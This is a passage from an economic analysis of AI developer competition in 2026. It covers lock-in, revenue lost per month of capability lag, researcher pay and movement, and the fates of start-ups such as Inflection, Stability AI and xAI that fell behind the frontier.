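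Customers' use of a model can also help its developer improve the next one, by showing where the current one fails. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a paper on AI and energy, describes a loop in which wider adoption generates data that raises capability further. Switching costs then help a developer keep its customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes argues that Anthropic needs to embed itself so deeply in its customers' work that leaving becomes almost impossible.

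Some customers also want only the best model, because a mistake in a long programming job can cost far more than the tokens. In a blog post, *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) accepts that individual models are commodities but argues that a developer can still profit by staying ahead.

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how effects like these can lead a whole market to adopt one product. His 1989 paper "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" models customers who arrive in random order and each make one permanent choice between two technologies. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

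Suppose half the customers are programmers, who value model A at 10 and model B at 6, and half are writers, who value A at 6 and B at 10. Everyone also gains 0.1 for each earlier customer of the model they choose. If A has *a* customers and B has *b*, a writer will choose A when

6 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*

This happens once A is more than 40 customers ahead. From then on every new customer chooses A, so its lead can only grow. The same applies to B if it gets more than 40 ahead. Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each new customer, like a running count of coin tosses, and it is certain to reach one limit or the other eventually. From an even start, each model has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the market tips after about 1,700 customers on average.

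Now suppose A's developer gives up a product and falls 20 customers behind. Its chance of winning drops to about 26 per cent. Without the 0.1 bonus, it would have lost only those 20 customers.

Arthur's customers choose only once, however, while many AI customers can choose a different model for every request. How far his result applies to AI depends largely on how often they switch.

### Why a lead might be worth little

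*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) describes the opposite possibility, in which models are interchangeable and prices fall to marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request. Switching can be very easy. OpenRouter, the marketplace Fradkin studied, gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface and can route each request by price or speed.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure because many companies can sell access to the same model. The analyst Nick Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that these models can set prices without winning much of the market. If an open-weight model does a job for $1, the maker of a closed model can charge only that dollar plus whatever its extra quality is worth to the buyer. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of a large model three days after launching a frontier model. Patience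 notes that Meta makes no money directly from either, so a company with another source of income can push down prices for developers that have no other income.

American firms already use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. In Fradkin's data from early 2025, the programming tools Cline and Roo Code sent a substantial amount of work to China's DeepSeek. These examples don't show how much revenue American developers have lost. Surveys of payments may miss much of the loss, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays no developer.

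Prices are falling. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance drops about 13-fold a year, or about 19 per cent a month. Nicolas cites this figure alongside another estimate of tenfold a year. Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for American businesses, sees the same trend in what its customers pay. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the effective price of tokens fell 41 per cent between March and early September 2026. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that it then fell another 21 per cent in a month.

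Profit margins are a better test of commoditization than falling prices, since running the models is also getting cheaper. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving its customers, before the cloud companies' share and other costs. It therefore charges nearly seven times its running costs, which a seller of a true commodity could not do.

That margin may not last. Kahn notes that Anthropic warns investors it may have to lower its token prices. Anthropic and OpenAI roughly halved some prices in late summer, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. Ramp's customers used more tokens, but their spending grew only 1.5 per cent across August and September.

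### When the lead changed hands

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026. The first-quarter figure for Anthropic below is its first-half revenue minus its second-quarter revenue.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion | 26% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 45% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% |
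| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 63% |

The shares overstate Anthropic's position because Anthropic counts more of its cloud partners' sales as revenue than OpenAI does, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) notes. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) warns against a direct comparison for this reason, though it still put Anthropic ahead by $19 billion to $21 billion a year in September. The accounting difference matters less when measuring each company's growth.

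OpenAI's run-rate revenue tripled, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It lost share because Anthropic grew even faster, but in a market that rewarded only the leader, OpenAI should have fared far worse. Together the two companies take 89 per cent of the revenue of AI start-ups, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. The market is very concentrated, but two companies share it, and the figure leaves out Google.

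OpenAI recovered in the third quarter, when its revenue grew nearly 50 per cent, up from 18 per cent in the second. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) credits competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a focus on agents. Business customers accounted for most of the recovery. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that business revenue doubled in three months while consumer revenue rose 20 per cent. OpenAI did not release GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model of the period, until September 4, so earlier models and lower prices must have produced much of the growth.

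Ramp's data also show whether businesses abandon one supplier when they take on another.

| Share of Ramp's business customers paying for AI | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14.3% | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 35.8% | 32.3% | 40.6% |
| Any AI supplier | 44.8% | 50.6% | 56.8% |

For the most part, the market does not reward only the leader. The share of businesses paying OpenAI dipped and then passed its old level, while the share paying Anthropic tripled. The October 2026 figures imply that at least 28.6 per cent of businesses, or at least half of those that buy AI, pay both companies, since the two shares add up to 85.4 per cent but only 56.8 per cent of businesses pay anyone. In an earlier report, *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian put the overlap at 16 per cent, up from 8 per cent a year before. He thought that companies might be trying out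 a second supplier before settling on one, but so far the overlap has only grown.

The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that the index counts which businesses pay but not how much they spend, and that it covers mostly American companies. A business that moves 90 per cent of its work to a rival but keeps a few subscriptions would count as a customer of both. According to Kharazian, 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, so decisions by a few hundred companies could matter more than everyone else's.

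Paying two suppliers makes it easier to switch, but customers do not always choose the model with the best test scores. Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, although it cost more ($3 per million input tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4 per cent against 72.9 per cent). Google at first limited how much developers could use Gemini, which exaggerates the gap in usage. Still, *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that many users pay more for quality or reliability, and concludes that models are not yet a commodity.

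Businesses still spend most of their AI budgets on the strongest models. In October, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5 per cent of AI spending in Ramp's data, up from 67.7 per cent a month earlier. Their share rose even though PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) had described customers turning to cheaper alternatives in August. Sol is itself a cheaper model, so part of the increase may come from customers saving money while still using frontier models.

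### What a month of lag costs

No one has directly measured how revenue responds to lag. The closest thing to an experiment is OpenAI's third quarter, when its business revenue doubled from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion while Anthropic's total revenue grew 47 per cent. OpenAI's business revenue therefore rose 36 per cent relative to Anthropic's, which means the lag had been keeping it about 27 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. If OpenAI closed a gap of two to four months, which is a guess, each month of lag had reduced its business revenue by 7 to 14 per cent.

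The same calculation for all of OpenAI's revenue gives less than 1 per cent a month, because its consumer business grew more slowly than Anthropic did. People who pay for ChatGPT apparently care much less than businesses do about which model is ahead.

Two other rough methods give higher figures. A developer too far behind to compete for the 69.5 per cent of spending that goes to top models could compete only for the other 30.5 per cent. One that could charge only the going price for an older level of performance would see that price fall by 17 to 19 per cent a month.

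| Evidence | Main assumption | Revenue lost per month of lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total revenue | It closed a gap of two to four months | Under 1% |
| OpenAI's business revenue | It closed a gap of two to four months | 7–14% |
| Spending on top models | A developer loses access to it after 6 to 12 months | 9–18% |
| Price of fixed performance | Sales volume stays the same and buyers have no loyalty | 17–19% |

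For a developer that sells mainly to businesses, a loss of 8 per cent of revenue for each month of lag is a reasonable middle estimate. It is near the bottom of the range for OpenAI's business revenue because price cuts and extra investment in its coding agent also contributed to that recovery. It is well below the price-based figure because customers show some loyalty and use more tokens when prices fall. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, each month of lag would cost about $5.4 billion a year. If the losses compound, a three-month lag would cost 22 per cent of revenue, a six-month lag 39 per cent and a year's lag 63 per cent.

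These losses are relative to what the developer would otherwise have earned, so its revenue could still rise in a market growing this quickly. The first weeks of lag might cost it almost nothing, because leading developers overtake one another every few months and a customer may wait for its next release. A lag that customers expected to be permanent would cost more.

The revenue loss would come quickly. In Fradkin's data, use of a new model jumps and then settles within weeks, and The State of AI reports that OpenAI's run-rate grew more than 20 per cent in July. Revenue can therefore shift within a quarter when the ranking of models changes, while compute contracts last for years. By the previous section's estimates, losing a tenth of its compute would set a developer back four days to about a month. At 8 per cent per month of delay, it would lose 1 to 9 per cent of its revenue.

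### Why restraint is not cheap in either market

In Arthur's model, even a leading developer risks losing the whole market if it gives up a few customers. With a lead of 20 customers, model A has a 74 per cent chance of winning, and giving up those 20 would reduce its chance to 50 per cent. A developer could safely give something up only if its lead had already tipped the market and would stay above the limit. No AI developer seems to be in that position. Anthropic's share of the two companies' revenue rose from 26 to 63 per cent within months, and new competitors can still enter. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3 per cent.

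In a commodity market, a follower would survive but could not pay for frontier training from its own revenue. Suppose competition had forced Anthropic to charge only a fifth more than the $2.4 billion it spent serving customers in the first half of 2026. It would have earned $2.9 billion for the same work instead of $16.3 billion, leaving about $0.5 billion towards the $9.7 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure for research and development. With margins that thin, giving up a capability would sacrifice little profit. But the developer would depend on outside money to stay at the frontier, while Google and Meta could pay for training from their advertising income.

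OpenAI already depends heavily on outside money, even though it is far from a commodity seller. In the third quarter it lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, spending more than two dollars for each dollar it earned. A developer in second place can evidently keep operating as long as investors expect it to do better later.

The market could also settle between the two extremes, with several developers near the frontier and each better at different things. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model developers that divide their resources among capabilities to win comparisons with rivals. They show that diminishing returns can bring many developers close to the frontier, while differences in what each developer does best keep the models distinct. Data from OpenRouter and LM Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, are consistent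 with this. Developers improve most in the categories where they trail, but keep some of their old strengths.

In such a market, a developer could trail overall and still keep the customers who value its speciality. It could also give up a capability where it was already weak without losing much. Anthropic would be much less protected if it gave up coding, because many of its customers come to it for coding.

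## Do researchers follow commercial success?

Revenue can also affect a developer's models through its staff. Researchers receive much of their pay in shares, and fast revenue growth raises the share price, which helps a developer attract and keep them. Share prices can change within a day, so a developer that gave up lucrative capabilities might lose researchers long before it ran short of chips. Researchers have tended to move to fast-growing developers, but they have also left very rich ones, and some have chosen a developer for its caution. Anthropic would probably lose few people through modest restraint, but it could lose many if it visibly fell behind for several years.

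### From share price to pay

In 2025, OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in shares, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). That comes to about $6 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the total at 46.2 per cent of revenue, against an average of about 6 per cent at 18 technology companies.

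Paying staff in shares leaves more cash for compute. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but a profit of $1.6 billion before share-based pay and non-cash donations. Those two costs therefore came to about $2.3 billion, roughly a quarter of what the company spent on compute.

Suppose an Anthropic engineer earns a $400,000 salary, near the top of the $320,000 to $405,000 range given for staff software engineers in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Suppose the engineer also receives 48,000 shares, a quarter of which vest (become the engineer's property) each year.

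| Share price | Shares vesting in a year | Total yearly pay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (price at the listing) | $996,000 | $1.40 million | |
| $105 (close on November 30) | $1,260,000 | $1.66 million | +19% |
| $64 (23% below the listing price) | $768,000 | $1.17 million | −16% |
| $41.50 (half the listing price) | $498,000 | $0.90 million | −36% |

The 23 per cent fall comes from the slower-growth case in the earlier valuation example. The lower share price would also make the engineer cheaper to poach. After one year, a rival would have to compensate the engineer for 36,000 unvested shares, which would cost about $3.0 million at $83 a share but only $2.3 million at $64.

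Anthropic could repair most of this damage by granting more shares. To offer a recruit the same $4 million at the lower price, it would need about 62,000 shares instead of 48,000. If it gave its 5,300 employees $10 billion of shares a year, which is more per person than OpenAI's average, the lower price would raise the yearly cost to other shareholders from about 0.67 to 0.87 per cent of the company.

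A developer cannot so easily replace the hope of a large gain by granting more shares. An employee who received $4 million of Anthropic shares in September 2025 would have held up to $33 million at the listing, less some dilution. A developer whose shares look unlikely to rise might have to compete by paying cash, which it then cannot spend on chips. But the listing has made a large gain less likely at Anthropic too, since another eightfold rise would make the company worth $12 trillion.

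### Where researchers have gone

Two companies have tracked staff moves using public information. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured how many recent recruits stayed. Zeki Data counted arrivals and departures in research and advanced engineering, and *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the counts.

| Developer | Hires from the past two years who stayed (2025) | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
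|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | | 3 (2025) | |

Both measures make fast-growing companies look better at keeping staff. A company that hires a lot has many hires per departure even if its people leave at an ordinary rate, and many of its recent recruits have had little time to leave. Combining Zeki's figures gives a fairer comparison. For every 100 researchers and engineers at the start of a year, Anthropic would lose about 7, a third of the roughly 21 OpenAI would lose. These estimates are rough because the growth rates cover several years and the departure figures cover only one.

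SignalFire also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, as Fortune (2025) reports. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic still earned far less than OpenAI, so these engineers were not simply moving to the company with the most revenue. They may have been following its faster growth or may have preferred its approach to safety, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

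Google earns far more than either company, yet DeepMind went from hiring about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left over the past year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet listed, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Google can match a salary, but success in AI raises its share price much less than it would an AI company's, because most of Google's profit comes from advertising.

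Some of DeepMind's problems came from pursuing revenue. Google organised the lab more tightly around its Gemini products and made it harder for researchers to publish. One former engineer said that people had joined a research lab "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Several famous researchers then founded companies with no comparable revenue. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, raised $1.1 billion for his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. A developer that gave up a product and left its researchers more time for open-ended work might keep some who would leave a more commercial rival.

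Evidence from China is similar. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the country's largest internet companies in a year, although top specialists there could earn 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) annually. Nearly 70 specialists left the AI model unit of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and about 30 of them joined its rival Tencent. Others across the industry left for start-ups or traditional industries.

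### What Meta's money bought

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Within weeks Meta hired several prominent OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators. It also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and recruited Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new lab. Wired reported that August that at least two of the lab's recruits had returned to OpenAI after less than a month.

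Money clearly drew researchers to Meta, but it did not quickly give the company a lead. About 16 months after the hiring campaign began, Meta still trailed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google despite its large data centres, though it might have done worse without the new researchers.

Meta paid for these offers from its advertising business. A company can therefore bid for researchers without earning much from AI, which weakens the link between AI revenue and talent. A developer with no other business also faces high offers for its staff, whether or not it shows restraint. Peter Walker notes in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that pay for AI engineers had risen more than 30 per cent in 12 months. OpenAI stopped making new employees wait a year for their first shares, which makes joining less risky for them.

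Start-ups have found it hard to keep staff even after raising a lot of money. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Six months later several of its researchers were leaving, some for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). By August 2026 it had lost four co-founders within a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese report on the competition for staff. Two days after announcing her departure, one of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly joined OpenAI to lead research on self-improving AI.

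### Researchers who want chips

Researchers also want computing power for their experiments. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a July 2025 interview with The Information that recruits asked for few subordinates and as many chips as possible. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, has said that a Meta researcher he tried to hire told him to come back when he had 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

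If compute shapes where researchers go, the two loops reinforce each other, because a developer that loses chips also loses people who could have used the remaining ones well. But DeepMind has lost staff despite Google's enormous supply of chips, so a large total is evidently not enough, and the amount a researcher can use matters more. A developer that dropped a product and gave the freed chips to its researchers could become more attractive for a while, until the lost revenue reduced its next compute contracts.

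Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 partly over compute and partly over safety. Leike had helped lead a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, and complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Leike then joined Anthropic, which had much less revenue than OpenAI at the time.

### Once the staff are rich

Employees at the leading developers have begun to cash in their shares. OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic's listing was worth far more to its staff. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts their combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million per employee. Individual holdings varied widely. *Anthropic CEO asks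 new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) includes an estimate that 598 employees other than the founders each held more than $100 million, together at least a quarter of the total.

Not all of this wealth is available at once. Before the listing, Anthropic planned to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering and considered unusually long lockups, periods in which insiders may not sell, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Shareholders can lose money while they wait, as employees who held on to their shares in the chipmaker Cerebras did when the price fell sharply in the six months after its listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

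Employees can still quit during a lockup, which only restricts when they can sell their shares. The Information's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of mass departures on the day of the listing, but it is too early to tell whether they will happen. Wealth could make restraint easier or harder. An employee with $44 million can put the company's purpose ahead of another 10 per cent on the share price, but can also afford to quit if the work becomes dull or troubling.

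### Recruiting through caution

Amodei's Race to the Top relies partly on recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and Amodei asks anyone who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. According to Fore, Amodei said in 2024 that a competitor that hears the same reason five times "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

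If this is right, restraint can attract researchers as well as drive them away. But Anthropic's advantage shrinks as other developers adopt its safer practices, because candidates have no reason to prefer Anthropic for a practice that every developer has adopted. The industry keeps the safer practice, and Anthropic needs another to stand out.

The evidence comes mostly from a chief executive describing the company's own influence. Candidates may also say they came for the mission because it sounds better than saying they came for the shares. A source cited by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* said that Amodei himself has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

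One applicant told Mills they were asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Such questions may help select people who would stay through a costly decision, but they may also select people who can guess the desired answer, especially as some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching.

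Anthropic treats the loss of its reputation for caution as a financial risk. It warns investors that if employees feel the company is not living up to its values, morale could suffer and people could leave. Restraint therefore helps Anthropic keep some of its employees, so giving it up to win revenue would also have a downside.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*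 (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt within their own companies. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the essay "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

Coxon and Robinson left because they thought their employers showed too little restraint, which is the opposite of what the flywheel argument implies. But two resignations hardly affect companies with thousands of employees, and there is no sign that either one weakened a model. They matter more as a warning that a developer can lose people over safety even when its revenue and share price are rising.

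If many people followed Bengio's advice, caution would become less useful for recruiting, because the researchers who value caution most would avoid every frontier developer, including the most careful one. The remaining researchers would, on average, care more about money and technical success, and would be more likely to leave a developer that held back.

### How many people restraint might cost

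Forms of restraint such as refusing a customer or not selling advertising barely change a researcher's work and may please the staff, but slowing capability research affects the people who came to do it. The frustration at DeepMind over Google's place in the AI race suggests that many researchers want to work on the best models, so a developer that fell well behind could lose them even if it kept paying generously.

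Anthropic could absorb some extra departures. If restraint doubled its departures from about 7 to 14 per 100 researchers and engineers a year, it would still lose a smaller share than OpenAI did by the same rough calculation, and OpenAI stayed at the frontier. Even a few departures could hurt badly, though, if they included the people who know how to run the largest training runs.

AI that does research, which Mowshowitz reads as the core of Anthropic's business plan, could make all of this less important. If it works, a developer could replace much of the lost labour with chips, which would weaken the loop through researchers and strengthen the loop through compute. That has not happened yet. In August 2026 Anthropic was still advertising more than 60 jobs in AI research and engineering, and OpenAI's reported hiring of Weng suggests that people who direct automated research may become more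 valuable before they become less valuable.

Automation would also reduce employees' influence. A company that depends on its researchers has to worry that they will leave if it ignores their concerns about safety. If AI systems did most of the researchers' work, the company could carry on without them.

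## What happened to developers that ran short of revenue?

Between March 2024 and January 2025, at least six well-known start-ups gave up training models to compete at the frontier. All had little revenue, and large companies hired the founders of three of them. Low revenue hurt them mainly by making it hard to raise money for the next, more expensive model. Elon Musk's xAI also had few customers but never ran short of money or chips, and its models fell behind for other reasons.

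| Developer | Money raised | Yearly revenue | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI (US) | About $1.5 billion | Almost none | March 2024 |
| Stability AI (UK) | Over $150 million | $11 million projected for 2023 | March 2024 |
| Adept (US) | About $415 million | Almost none | June 2024 |
| Character.AI (US) | About $190 million | About $30 million by mid-2025 | August 2024 |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | Over $500 million announced, much of it not equity | Under €1 million in 2023 | September 2024 |
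| 01.AI (China) | Several hundred million dollars | About $14 million in 2024 | January 2025 |

These were private companies, so most of the figures come from press reports. None of the six has returned to the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists the top model on each of nine tests in the October 2026 version of its index, and all of them come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or Moonshot.

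### Three teams that went to large companies

Inflection made a free chatbot called Pi. The company raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In March 2024 it released a model that, by Inflection's own tests, came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the training compute. Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the roughly 70 staff. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, chiefly to license its models.

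Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about six million monthly users who paid nothing, and staying near the frontier would have cost the company billions of dollars more. Microsoft made its offer before Inflection reached a crisis, when its model was not obviously weak and there was no public sign that the company was about to run out of cash. Inflection turned to software for businesses, and its new chief executive told TechCrunch later that year that the company was no longer trying to build the next generation of models.

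Adept wanted to build an agent that could operate office software. It showed impressive demonstrations but never sold a product widely. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and much of the staff, and reportedly paid about $330 million for a licence. Adept said that if it had continued developing its own general models, it would have had to spend much of its attention on fundraising. Adept's explanation is the most direct evidence in these cases for the flywheel argument's second premise, that lower revenue means less investment.

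About 20 million people a month used Character.AI to talk to invented characters, but few of them paid. In August 2024 Google paid the company $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google in 2021. Character.AI's interim chief executive told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become far too expensive even for a large start-up. The company then built on models that other developers had released. A year later it was still in business, with a revenue run-rate of about $30 million, so its customers evidently did not need it to train a frontier model.

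### Unpaid bills and free rivals

Stability AI came closest to the collapse that the flywheel argument predicts. In 2022 it released Stable Diffusion, one of the best image generators of its time, as a free download. Forbes reported that the company expected to spend $99 million on compute in 2023 and $54 million on wages and other costs, against revenue of $11 million. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024. By then Stability owed cloud companies almost $100 million, according to The Information. New investors put in $80 million that June, after suppliers forgave the debt and released the company from about $300 million of future payments. Several researchers behind Stable Diffusion had already left, and they founded a competitor, Black Forest Labs. Stability survived as a smaller company that makes tools for film, music and advertising.

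In Stability's case, the lack of revenue did come first, partly because the company gave its best product away. But Stability's projected revenue would have covered 11 per cent of its compute bill for 2023, while Anthropic's covered only a little over 9 per cent. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic anyway, whereas investors had lost confidence in Stability's management and its founder had quarrelled with several of them.

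Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, set out to be a European rival to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million of funding, but only about €110 million of that was equity. Much of the rest was research grants and promised orders. Its models had fallen well behind American ones by then, and its revenue that year was under €1 million. In September 2024 it switched to software that helps companies and governments use AI models, including other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business. Its weak models were probably at least as much a cause of its low sales as a result of them.

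01.AI, founded in Beijing by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had a stronger model. Its Yi-Lightning ranked sixth on the comparison site LM Arena in October 2024, and Lee put the training cost at about $3 million. Three months later Lee said that 01.AI would leave the largest models to big companies, and part of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Chinese developers had been cutting prices sharply since the spring, and DeepSeek was giving away models at least as good as 01.AI's. By March 2025, 01.AI was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models. Another Chinese start-up, Baichuan, narrowed its work to medicine at about the same time. 01.AI lacked revenue largely because its rivals charged so little, and spending more on training would not have changed that.

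### xAI had the chips but not the customers

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and a year later it got its first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, running in 122 days. The accounts of SpaceX's AI segment, which combine xAI with the social network X, show revenue of $3.2 billion for 2025. According to the newsletter FundaAI, $1.84 billion of that came from advertising on X and $1.36 billion from everything else, including the Grok models. The segment's capital expenditure was $12.7 billion, more than nine times its non-advertising revenue.

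xAI's low revenue from Grok did not stop it from getting compute. Outside investors covered the gap at first. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, then absorbed xAI in February 2026, and Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials* describes SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, as in effect subsidising xAI's spending. SpaceX listed its shares in June and ended that month with $100 billion in cash and securities, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Its computing capacity had grown from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in a year.

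Staff and engineering problems did more damage to xAI. Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026) describes a wave of departures that included eight co-founders. The team responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model, shrank from more than 20 people to fewer than five in the year to May 2026. The coding project changed leaders at least four times within months, and the company accidentally deleted important training data. It had also trained its coding model on Claude's answers for months, and its engineers found ways to continue after Anthropic cut off their access.

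Colossus 1 was awkward to use for training one large model because it contained several generations of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that its network was ageing and that engineers faced delays when they tried to link the site with two others more than ten miles away (cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). xAI moved Grok's training to the newer Colossus 2, leaving a huge number of chips idle at Colossus 1 while Anthropic was rationing its customers' use of Claude.

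Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* that in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 chips across its Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month. A few weeks later Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, the blogger Alderson (2026) calculated that the two contracts would repay the roughly $40 billion cost of building the data centres in about 18 months, not counting running costs and wear. Alderson suspected that SpaceX also wanted to look better to investors before its listing, but thought the shortage of chips was real.

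| Period | AI segment revenue | Known sources | AI capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $1.84 billion from advertising | $12.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.56 billion | $1.6 billion from cloud contracts | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.56 billion | $0.54 billion from advertising | $16.4 billion |

In the second quarter, Grok and X's advertising together earned less than $1 billion. The third-quarter figures in EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) do not separate Grok from compute rental or Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion that quarter, its first as a listed company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

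### Grok's return to the frontier and its retreat

Renting out so many chips did not immediately leave Grok behind. SpaceX and Cursor introduced Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Musk called it roughly comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.7, though Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, thought SpaceX was late to the market for coding models. Grok 4.6 followed in August and scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with OpenAI's best model and just behind Anthropic's two best, which scored 63 and 62. Artificial Analysis's *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) also found it cheaper than Claude Opus 5, at $2 rather than $5 per million tokens read and $6 rather than $25 per million written.

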